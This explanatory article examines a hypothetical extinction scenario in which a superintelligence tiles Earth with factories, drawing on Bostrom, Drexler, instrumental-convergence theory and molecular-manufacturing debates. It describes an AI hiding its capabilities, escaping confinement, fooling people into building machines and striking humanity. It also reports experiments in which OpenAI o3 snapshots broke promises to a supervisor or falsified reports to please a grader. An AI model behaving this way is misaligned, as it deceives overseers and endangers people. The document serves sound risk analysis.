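# Habitat destruction by a superintelligence's industrial construction

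## What is the scenario, and what does it assume?

Habitat destruction by a superintelligence's industrial construction is a hypothetical cause of human extinction. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including science and engineering. In the scenario, such an AI covers the Earth's surface with machinery to pursue its own goals, which need not include killing anyone. People die because the land, air and water they depend on are now used for something else.

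The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes the scenario in two sentences in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*. An AI with molecular factories starts construction projects that, "perhaps within days or weeks, tile all of the Earth's surface". It might build nuclear or solar power plants, supercomputers with cooling towers, rocket launch sites, or anything else that helps it get what it values.

Humans have done this to other species, though more slowly. Bostrom notes that croplands and pastures cover about 35% of the ice-free land, and that by a typical estimate people take nearly a quarter of what the world's plants produce. The farmers who cleared that land mostly wanted fields, and the loss of whatever lived there was incidental. *Superintelligence*, a review essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) with the same title as the book, says Bostrom expects an AI with alien values to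 care about people roughly as much as builders care about the ants under a construction site. Goertzel doubts that extinction is the likely result, but the comparison illustrates how construction can destroy a habitat without that being its aim.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the concrete details, which nobody can know in advance. He defends the more abstract claim that a superintelligence with no intellectual peers would probably rearrange the Earth's resources into whatever structures best serve its goals, if no effective safety measures were in place beforehand. He says a concrete story sets at best a lower bound on how quickly it could do so, because the AI may find a faster route than any human can think of. That's fair, but a story sets a lower bound only if it could really happen. If molecular factories can't exist, or can't multiply in days, the tiled-planet story sets no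 bound on speed, and the abstract claim needs other support.

### Two endings to a takeover

The passage comes at the end of a longer scenario, which Bostrom divides into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but still depends on its programmers for most of the work. In the second, the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than they are. Each improvement it makes to itself now also makes it better at making further improvements, so its abilities increase rapidly.

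By the end of this phase the AI has what Bostrom calls superpowers: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Technology research matters most for habitat destruction, because the scenario requires factories that humans haven't designed.

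Next, in the covert preparation phase, the AI hides how capable it has become and acts docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out. It spreads over the internet, raises money, and finds a way to act on the physical world, through automated laboratories or people it has hired or fooled. Bostrom borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, a gullible accomplice mixes the vials that arrive by courier, and the resulting proteins form a crude molecular machine that builds better ones. If a plan like this works, the AI ends the phase with secret manufacturing equipment.

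Observers would learn very little from good behaviour during this period, because a friendly AI and an unfriendly one both have reasons to cooperate while they are weak. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an unfriendly AI stops cooperating because it no longer needs to.

In the last phase the AI acts in the open, and here Bostrom allows for two endings. One is a strike. The AI kills the human species at the outset and disables any automatic systems that could oppose it. It might have spread a microscopic stock of replicating weapons around the world beforehand, too thin for anyone to detect, so that at a set time they produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots from every square metre of ground. The other ending is habitat destruction, and Bostrom attaches a condition to it: the AI has to be sure that humans can't interfere. In that case it may not bother to target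 people. It simply starts building. (It might still take human brains apart and scan them, if they held information it could use.)

Habitat destruction is the more demanding of the two scenarios because it assumes an AI with nothing to fear from people, whereas an AI that still had something to fear would have reason to strike first. It's also not obvious that an AI with nothing to fear would leave people alone until construction reached them. Anything that can cover a planet in weeks can presumably kill its inhabitants with little extra effort, and even a faint chance of sabotage might make that effort worthwhile. A real case could easily combine the two, with the AI first attacking armies and power grids and then building without regard for everyone else.

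Habitat destruction still deserves separate treatment because even complete surrender would not prevent it. If AI killed people only out of fear, humanity could in principle protect itself by posing no threat. In this scenario, the AI wants the land people live on, whether or not they threaten it.

### Molecular factories and doubling times

The construction in Bostrom's passage could cover continents in a fortnight, far faster than ordinary construction, because it uses molecular manufacturing, which builds objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that copy themselves, reprints his description of how it might work.

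Drexler starts with an "assembler", a box of about a million atoms with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape carries instructions, much like punched paper. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm presses each one into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it. Adding a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals, some spare arms and a simple computer makes a replicator, which is a machine or set of machines that can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Drexler estimates the total at under 150 million atoms but assumes a billion to be safe. An arm that places a million atoms per second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take to copy themselves in good conditions.

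The number of machines grows exponentially when the copies also make copies. If one machine starts the process and the number of machines doubles in every period T, there are 2^(t/T) machines after time t. T is called the doubling time. If a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be 2^36 machines, or about 68 billion, after the same ten hours. Drexler estimates that the population would weigh a ton in less than a day.

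The calculation assumes that Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, surrounded by food and energy, but most of the Earth's surface doesn't offer those conditions. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, T. The same 36 doublings take about five weeks if T is one day and 36 years if T is one year. The slower case is a different scenario, because elections and wars could happen while the replicators are still multiplying.

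A swarm of bacterium-sized machines also isn't much use to an AI that wants nuclear reactors. Drexler's later work deals with larger products. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, describes a factory design that he published in 1992. The factory takes in small organic molecules in solution, then sorts and orients them. In ten stages, progressively larger machines assemble them into progressively larger parts. After about an hour, the factory produces an object that weighs about a kilogram and is roughly 20 centimetres across. If such factories can also make and assemble all the parts of another factory, they are collectively a replicator, even though no component inside them could copy itself. The scenario requires this kind of replicator.

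### From grey goo to boiling oceans

An older scenario that sounds similar is "grey goo", in which free-roaming replicators turn the living world into copies of themselves. Robert Freitas suggested a more exact term, global ecophagy, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000). The warning goes back to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which describes tough artificial "bacteria" that eat anything, spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. It also describes artificial plants that could crowd out real ones, even with leaves no better than the solar cells of the time, and fill the world with foliage that nothing can eat. The artificial plants are the closer precursor to Bostrom's scenario, because the harm comes from what takes up the space.

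In Bostrom's scenario, the AI directs the construction and uses self-replicating factories as tools. Once there are enough factories, they can stop copying themselves and make solar panels instead. This differs from the usual grey-goo story, in which someone releases replicators by accident, or at most as an act of vandalism, and they only make more replicators, with no one directing them.

Goo would also have to meet more engineering requirements than a factory. According to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group quoted by Freitas and Merkle, each particle would have to move through the environment, keep out ultraviolet light and hostile chemicals, carry its full blueprints and the computers to read them, break down whatever chemicals it met, and build copies of itself from the result, all in one tiny package. A factory avoids most of these requirements. It can stay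 in one place under a roof, and its fabricators are inert if someone unplugs them. The group concluded that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of producing goo by accident, but thought someone might one day build it on purpose.

Drexler himself came round to a similar position. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that fear of runaway replicators had damaged public debate about nanotechnology. He also reported that he and Chris Phoenix had concluded in a paper that manufacturing systems are simpler and more efficient when they don't replicate themselves.

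Phoenix and Drexler observed that safe factories need no ability to move about or to use natural resources. This is a good answer to the worry about accidents, but a much weaker one to the worry about a superintelligence. A careful human designer would leave those abilities out, but an AI bent on covering the planet would have to include them. Its factories would have to use rock, seawater and air as raw materials, because nobody would deliver purified chemicals to every square kilometre of the Sahara. That brings back the difficult problem of processing raw natural materials, though in an easier form, since a building has far more room for the equipment than a machine the size of a speck of dust.

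The two ideas have stayed close in the literature. Bostrom cites Freitas on ecophagy in this part of the book, but only for the strike, and he gives no source for the construction passage. The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, ends with a superintelligence that pushes its technology to the limits of physics and, in chapter 9, boils the oceans as coolant. On the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* refers readers curious about the boiling to Freitas's work on ecophagy, although the machines use the oceans to get rid of heat and don't, strictly speaking, eat them. Bostrom's supercomputers already had cooling towers in 2014, so the 2025 scenario differs mostly in scale.

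Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending their best guess. They grant that each technology in it is speculative, and say it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits somehow. Their list of technologies also includes botulinum toxin, possibly delivered by tiny drones, so the same chapter covers both the construction and a weapon suited to Bostrom's strike.

### The assumptions

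The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, laid out Bostrom's general argument as a set of explicit premises. One of them is that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control. For the general argument one premise about power may be enough. For a planet tiled in weeks it hides a good deal of engineering, and it helps to take it apart. Given that someone builds a superintelligence in the first place, the scenario assumes that:

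1. The AI has open-ended goals, so that more energy, matter and computing power always help it.
2. It can act without being stopped, either because nobody notices in time or because nobody is strong enough.
3. Molecular factories are possible, and can make large and varied products from common raw materials.
4. The AI can develop them soon after it becomes superintelligent.
5. The factories multiply fast enough, which means a doubling time of days at most.
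6. Physical limits on heat, energy, materials and transport permit construction on this scale and at this pace.
7. The AI does not spare people, for instance by leaving them enough of the planet to live on.

Any of these assumptions could be rejected. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that wherever clever design can't replace physical experiments, the AI's lead will depend on its access to laboratory equipment, which affects how soon it could build the factories. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, questions more broadly whether greater intelligence brings greater power at all. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have not taken over. One can reply that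 a superintelligence by definition does engineering and elephants don't, but this only helps if there is something decisive to engineer, so the argument still depends on whether the factories are possible.

Goertzel complains that writers in this genre show that a terrible outcome is possible and then talk as if they had shown that it is likely. That mistake is easy to make with a list of seven assumptions. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all seven hold would be about 8%. The 70% is arbitrary, and the assumptions are certainly not independent (an AI that can outwit every government is also more likely to be good at molecular design), so the calculation only illustrates how quickly a series of plausible steps can become improbable.

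Bostrom's estimate of "days or weeks" assumes working molecular factories, a short doubling time, and physical limits loose enough for the doubling to continue until the surface is full. He counts that time from the start of construction, so how soon the AI develops the factories only affects when construction begins.

The deaths require fewer assumptions. The AI must always have a use for more construction, make no room for people, and be impossible for anyone to stop. It must also have some means of building on a planetary scale, which could be ordinary robots that build more robots. Speed still matters, because the assumption that nobody can stop the AI is more plausible if construction is fast. An AI that takes thirty years to build, rather than three weeks, has to stay ahead of its opponents for all that time, in full view of everyone it is displacing.

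## Why would an AI build on that scale, and in a hurry?

An AI that covered the Earth with power plants would probably want them only as an instrumental goal, meaning a goal pursued as a means to some final goal. The scenario is much more worrying if many different final goals would lead an AI to build on that scale. If only a few peculiar goals did, an AI could have strange values and still leave the planet's surface alone.

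In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with almost any goal would develop certain drives, including to protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers deliberately counteracted those drives. A later essay on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computers to run on, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks.

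Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, split the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. His 2014 book lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources as intermediate goals of this kind.

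Applied to construction, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The AI has a final goal and chooses the plan that serves it best.
2. Nearly every goal takes matter to build with, energy to run things, and computing power to plan.
3. With more of these, the AI can still carry out every plan it had before, and it can also carry out some better ones.
4. The Earth's surface offers a great deal of matter and energy within easy reach.
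5. So the AI takes it, unless taking it costs the AI something it cares about.

None of the steps in the list involves hostility. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* quotes Yudkowsky's illustration that filling a galaxy with happy beings takes matter and energy, and so does making paperclips. The third step is more questionable than it looks, though, because whether the extra plans are any better depends on the goal.

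### An AI that wants digits of pi

Suppose someone asks an AI to compute as many digits of pi as it can. Pi has infinitely many digits, so there is always another to compute, and each takes computing time. The AI could start immediately on the computers it has, or build more first.

A simple model shows how much an AI gains by building hardware before it computes. Suppose its hardware doubles every T years while it builds, and it computes nothing in the meantime. If the deadline is D years away and the AI builds for the first s years, the number of digits it computes is proportional to 2^(s/T) × (D − s). This is largest when s = D − 1.44T. With a doubling time of one year and a deadline in 30 years, the AI should build for about 28 and a half years and compute for the last year and a half. It would compute about 19 million times as many digits as if it had started right away. The gain is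 this large even though a doubling time of one year is very slow by the standards of Bostrom's scenario.

Under the formula, an AI without a deadline should never stop building. In practice, it would stop when it ran out of material within reach, and by then the Earth's surface would be gone. *Superintelligence 8* gives Bostrom's estimate that the matter and energy of the accessible universe could support at least about 10^85 computational operations. Even if every operation produced a digit, which is far too generous, the AI would still have infinitely many left to compute.

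A request for a single answer can have a similar effect if the AI wants to be as certain as possible that the answer is right. Say it has worked out the millionth digit of pi and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of a mistake. An independent check that would catch 99.9% of mistakes brings the doubt down to about one in a million, and another check to one in a billion. The doubt never reaches zero, so another check on another computer always helps a little. (Real checks are rarely independent. If the flaw is in the AI's own reasoning, a thousand more machines may repeat it.)

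### Goals that run out

Many goals give an AI no reason to build on that scale. An AI whose goal is to compute the first million digits of pi can do so on a laptop, so another power plant wouldn't help. Short deadlines also remove the incentive. In the model above, if the deadline is less than 1.44 doubling times away, the AI does best by never building. Designers could also write a limit on the means into the goal, such as "as many digits as possible on this computer".

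Diminishing returns would limit an AI's construction less than they limit human construction. The thousandth power plant may help much less than the first, but it still helps, so an AI that always picks the best plan will build it unless it has some reason not to. An AI that cares about only one thing has fewer such reasons than humans, who get tired, have other things to do, and face complaints from their neighbours.

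An AI with a finite goal can also have reason to keep adding hardware for a long time. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The AI could stop once it had a proof, but until then more computers would make success more likely or bring it sooner. A finite goal is therefore reassuring only if the AI can reach it with modest resources.

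### The million paperclips

Bostrom doesn't think even an easy, finite goal is safe. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that wants to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, a sensible reasoner would still not be completely certain it had succeeded, since it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. If the AI picks whichever plan gives the highest probability that exactly a million paperclips exist, it will count them again, then build better instruments to count with and bigger computers to think about how it might be wrong. It will always have a use for more resources, even though it needs no more paperclips.

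This depends on the AI maximising the probability of success. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success could stop after counting them once. Bostrom replies that such an AI, often called a satisficer, isn't safe either, because a plan to cover the planet in counting machines also meets that threshold and nothing in the goal rules it out. But nothing in the goal favours that plan either, and it is much more elaborate than the task requires.

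Even a maximiser might stop early, because taking over the world is risky. Suppose the AI is almost certain that it has its million paperclips, and that taking over the world to check would raise the probability by one in a billion. Suppose also that if the attempt failed, people might switch the AI off and melt down the paperclips, which would lower the probability by one in a thousand. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about one in a million. A very slight preference for using less electricity could also outweigh a gain of one in a billion.

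The AI that wants digits of pi should try to build even if it will almost certainly fail, provided that it values every digit equally and construction would give it 19 million times as many. An AI with an open-ended goal might therefore attempt a takeover long before it was likely to succeed. An AI with a bounded goal would build on a planetary scale only if it were nearly sure to win, as Bostrom's scenario assumes it is.

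### Why the AI might hurry

*Rational agents have universal drives* gives two reasons for acquiring resources quickly. An agent that gets them sooner can use them for longer, and it can stop others from using them.

The first reason looks very strong while factories are multiplying. If they double every week, an AI that starts four weeks late has a sixteenth of the factories it would otherwise have had on any given date. But once the planet is full, the late starter has lost only four weeks of a fully built planet's output, or about one part in 13 million over a million years of computing. An AI with ambitions beyond the Earth would also lose the fuel that stars burn in the meantime, but for a patient agent this too is a small loss compared with a very long future. If a year of extra preparation made success even slightly more likely, such an agent would probably take the year.

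Opponents are a better reason to hurry. As long as people can bomb the AI's factories, or another AI with other goals might appear, there is some chance each month that the AI will lose everything. If that chance were 1% a month, a year's delay would reduce what the AI could expect to achieve by about 11%.

Opponents also give an AI a reason to wait at first. If it started digging while armies could still stop it, it would reveal itself, so in Bostrom's scenario it prepares in secret. Its best plan would be to take as long as necessary over the secret preparations and then finish the visible construction as fast as possible.

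An AI's strongest reason to build quickly is the risk that humans will interfere. But Bostrom's condition for habitat destruction is that the AI is sure they can't, which removes that reason. It would still lose a little by delaying, and it might fear other AIs. That may be enough to make a maximiser hurry, since a small gain is better than none. However, because the gain from speed is so small, fairly modest engineering advantages of building slowly, such as wasting less material, could be enough to stretch construction from weeks to years.

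### Would it be a maximiser at all?

Everything so far assumes an agent that ranks plans by how well they serve a goal and picks the best one. Goertzel, in his review of Bostrom, objects that this describes only one way of building AI, reward maximisation, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat its dangers as dangers of AI in general. He contrasts it with what David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas call "open-ended intelligence", in which a system constantly reorganises itself in close contact with its surroundings and can develop beyond what it was. Goertzel thinks the dangers look much smaller from this point of view.

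They aren't obviously smaller. Life is an open-ended, self-organising process with no final goal, and it has spread over nearly every surface where it can survive. Goertzel's complaint that the argument covers only some kinds of AI is fair, but companies now train their leading models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. A system trained this way still needn't want rewards or try to maximise anything.

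In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of a perfectly rational agent but questions whether it would want the things on Bostrom's list. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and uses decision theory to work out what she will probably choose. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires, and to prefer choices that leave her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and thinks we should give no better than even odds that she will promote them. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer leaving a desert untouched as filling it with solar panels.

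An obvious reply is that resources matter because of what they let an agent do later, which a model of a single choice can't capture. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room with nine more doors, each with a different outcome. If Sia values all ten outcomes at random, her favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten. Energy and raw materials seem to work like the second door. How much this supports Bostrom's argument depends on how many options the AI closes off by acquiring them. For example, an AI that paves over the Amazon loses the option of having a rainforest there the next year. It seems plausible that resources open more options than they close, but Gallow is right that this has to be shown and doesn't follow from rationality alone.

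Nobody will choose a superintelligence's desires at random, however, so much depends on how training shapes them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces goals. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, quotes their view that a mind "being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". They use "want" broadly enough to say that the chess program Stockfish wants to win, because it defends its pieces and lays traps. Kraus objects that their case relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, and that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause training, test the model and change it.

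Stockfish also contrasts with Omohundro's chess robot. It wants to win in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, and it plays far better than any human, but it has never tried to get a bigger computer. It considers only sequences of chess moves. A goal gives an AI a reason to acquire hardware only if the AI knows about hardware and can do something to get it. A superintelligence would certainly know about hardware, so Stockfish doesn't refute the argument, but it does show that an AI can pursue a goal skilfully while considering only actions within a narrow domain.

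Some researchers doubt that "goal" is the right word for what language models have. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of computations that are triggered by particular contexts and influence behaviour, such as a rule to grab rubbish whenever it appears near the centre of view. A system with many thousands of such patterns might be extremely good at its work without always trying to increase any one quantity. It is less clear whether it would stay that way. Training strengthens patterns that lead to success, so training on enough long and difficult projects may come to favour patterns of planning ahead and gathering resources.

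### What training has produced so far

Researchers have begun to measure this for one motive, reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out which answers its grader, the automated process that scores them, will score highly, and gives those. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and involves no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves just like one that serves its users whenever the answers users want are also the ones that score highest.

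Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe. They used a language model to write two sets of false documents, thousands in all, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader likes, the model is following the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but worked less well on a model trained to please users.

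They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The snapshots' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

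The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. A snapshot from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, where the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

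vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or something about the o3 run may have been unusual.

There is some theoretical reason to think that more varied training encourages reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to measure the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed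 amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, illustrates how this might happen. In each training environment, an AI can either reason about reward or rely on a skill specific to that environment. Whichever approach it uses more improves faster, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. The habit of asking what the grader wants is useful almost anywhere, unlike a trick for formatting spreadsheets. If this habit gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it eventually wins out over them when there are enough environments, even if it was very rare at the start. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several assumptions are unrealistic, including that progress with one approach never helps the other. It also notes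 that the same analysis could apply to power-seeking, if power-seeking earned reward in enough of the training environments. That would be much closer to what Omohundro had in mind.

These results fall far short of showing an AI that wants to cover a planet. The late o3 snapshot broke a promise about an editing tool to pass some tests, and once the tests pass, more computers add nothing to that goal. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and their method doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal. For planetary construction, a model would have to care about reward beyond its current task, and want either unlimited reward or perfect security for it. It would also have to keep that goal while becoming vastly more intelligent. Neither the o3 experiments nor the Olmo replication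 tested for any of these conditions.

One can still imagine reward-seeking leading to construction on a large scale. Højmark and colleagues suggest that, in the limit, a reward-seeker might try to seize the process that produces its reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* describes an extreme version in which the AI wipes out humanity, builds an impenetrable fortress around its processors and then sets its own reward to infinity. Changing a number takes hardly any hardware, so the fortress would only protect the reward. Like the example of the AI that endlessly recounts a million paperclips, this scenario depends on the doubtful assumption that the AI will go to any lengths for a tiny increase in certainty. The post's author replied that a reward-seeker might also behave well without a grader, if it considered what a good grader would have rewarded.

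## Can factories that build with single molecules exist?

An AI can't cover the planet in weeks with bulldozers and cranes. In Bostrom's scenario it uses molecular factories, which nobody has ever built. A superintelligence could presumably build things that people can't, but physics and chemistry would still constrain it, and they may or may not allow such a factory. The factories also have to turn common raw materials into large and varied products, including all the parts of more factories, so a machine that could make only diamonds would not be enough.

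### From a reactive molecule to a finished product

Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. They choose the temperature, solvent and catalyst so that the collisions mostly produce what they want. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it onto a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that a chemical bond forms only there. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares ordinary chemistry to shaking a bag of Lego bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand.

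*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) is a magazine feature that consists mostly of letters between Drexler and his best-known critic. It includes Drexler's picture of one such step. A tool carries a reactive group of carbon atoms to the workpiece and inserts it into a strained double bond. A quarter turn of the tool breaks one of the two bonds between the tool and the carbon group, and a pull breaks the other. The carbon stays on the workpiece, and the machine swaps the empty tool for a loaded one.

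In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler estimates that one molecular device could perform more than a million such operations per second. Chris Phoenix calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a device placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a single gram, because atoms are so small.

A useful factory would therefore need an enormous number of devices working in parallel, and some way to join their tiny products. Drexler's solution is convergent assembly, the principle behind the ten stages of the 1992 factory. Freitas and Merkle describe early stages in which production lines called mills make blocks up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Robot arms then assemble the blocks into larger parts. The process needs few stages because the parts get bigger so quickly. Drexler points out that if every part of a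 car consisted of a thousand smaller parts, only ten levels of assembly would separate cars from molecules.

The copying times in this literature are much shorter than an ordinary factory's because the robot arms contain so few atoms relative to how fast they place them. The arm in Drexler's design has about four million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle allow ten million for the arm with its supports. At a million atoms per second, a ten-million-atom arm would take ten seconds to place its own mass. Even if 99% of the factory's mass were frames, pipes and other machinery that places no atoms, the factory could process its own mass in 1,000 seconds.

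Drexler's own estimates are similar. His 1992 list of capabilities includes production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, quotes this list in its investigation of the field. The one-kilogram factory he works through in detail would copy itself in about an hour. The figure of 1,000 seconds comes from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). There he starts from devices that could perform 100 million reactions per second and cuts this to one million to allow for the rest of the factory. He concludes that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

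The scenario doesn't depend on the exact copying time. A factory that takes 24 times as long as the one-hour estimate still copies itself in a day, and one that takes 10,000 times as long needs more than a year.

Errors are a more serious problem. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler says that stiff arms could keep errors to one in a trillion operations, and that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place". A cube of diamond one micrometre across contains about 180 billion atoms. If each atom takes one operation, roughly one cube in six would have an error, and a kilogram of product would have about 50 trillion. Most errors in a beam would be harmless, but one in a bearing might jam it. The contents list of *Nanosystems* accordingly includes redundancy and machines that stop when something goes wrong.

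The scheme soon fails if the error rate is worse. Most chemists would be very pleased with one mistake in a million, but at that rate only about one in 55 arms of four million atoms would be flawless. The factory would have to find and discard the other 54, or tolerate many defects.

The factory's inputs would be small molecules made mostly of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. In the Open Philanthropy interview, Drexler suggests that a separate chemical processor could extract the elements from whatever material is available, and that air could supply several of them. He guesses that this would take perhaps five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy. He also says that an efficient factory would need specialised machinery for each kind of input. A general-purpose factory would therefore be a large collection of special-purpose ones, and someone would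 have to design each of them.

### What living cells show

Self-copying molecular factories already exist. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* gives the example of algae, which are about a micrometre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, which read instructions from a molecule called messenger RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies. The chain then folds into a protein. With different instructions, the same ribosome makes a different protein. Bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines all have essentially the same ribosomes.

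Algae are working molecular factories, so neither the jiggling of molecules caused by heat nor quantum uncertainty can make all such factories impossible. Algae also meet the scenario's requirement for a doubling time of days at most, at least in good conditions, though in the open sea they often run short of iron.

But algae only make more algae. Cells don't make steel, copper wire, silicon crystals or turbines. An AI that could only reprogram algae might fill a good deal of the sea with them and still have no supercomputers. (In a roundabout way cells do make power stations, since ribosomes build people and people build power stations. That takes decades and a lot of mining.)

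According to the website, cells set a lower bound on what is possible. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things, such as bone and the lignin that stiffens wood. So an engineer could use ribosomes to make protein tools, use those to make better tools out of stronger materials, and eventually make tools that place individual atoms. Proteins are a weak starting material because the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and by some measures hundreds of times weaker.

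Such factories could be possible even though evolution has not built them. According to the website, evolution can only reach designs through small changes that are each useful on their own, and a robot arm is useless until it is finished. Even freely rotating wheels, which are simple and useful, seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules.

This is a good reason not to infer much from the absence of diamond-building bacteria. But it isn't evidence that they are possible, since evolution would also have failed to produce them if they were impossible. People knew from birds that heavy things can fly, but they learned by building aircraft that machines can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy.

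Cells are also close to the physical limits in some respects. The physicist Jeremy England calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics allows for something that grows as fast and lasts as long. There is probably much more room for improvement in strength and in the range of materials, but biology offers the least evidence in those areas.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

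The best-known attack on Drexler's proposal came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Smalley was an admirer at first, and told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had set off his own work in nanotechnology. But in 2001 he said in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in Scientific American, that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

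Smalley gave two reasons. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, was that a machine would need fingers to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it completely. He argued that because the fingers are themselves made of atoms, that many wouldn't fit in a space a nanometre across. The second, the sticky fingers problem, was that the atom being moved would bond to the finger, so the machine often couldn't release it in the right place.

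In the open letter that begins the exchange in Baum, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together and so don't need to be held individually. He argued that an assembler could do precise chemistry without fingers, as ribosomes do.

Smalley responded to the mention of ribosomes by arguing that an assembler that works like an enzyme or a ribosome can do precise chemistry but needs water. It then can't make anything unstable in water, which rules out most of the materials modern technology is built on. If it works without water, he wrote, it relies on a vast area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

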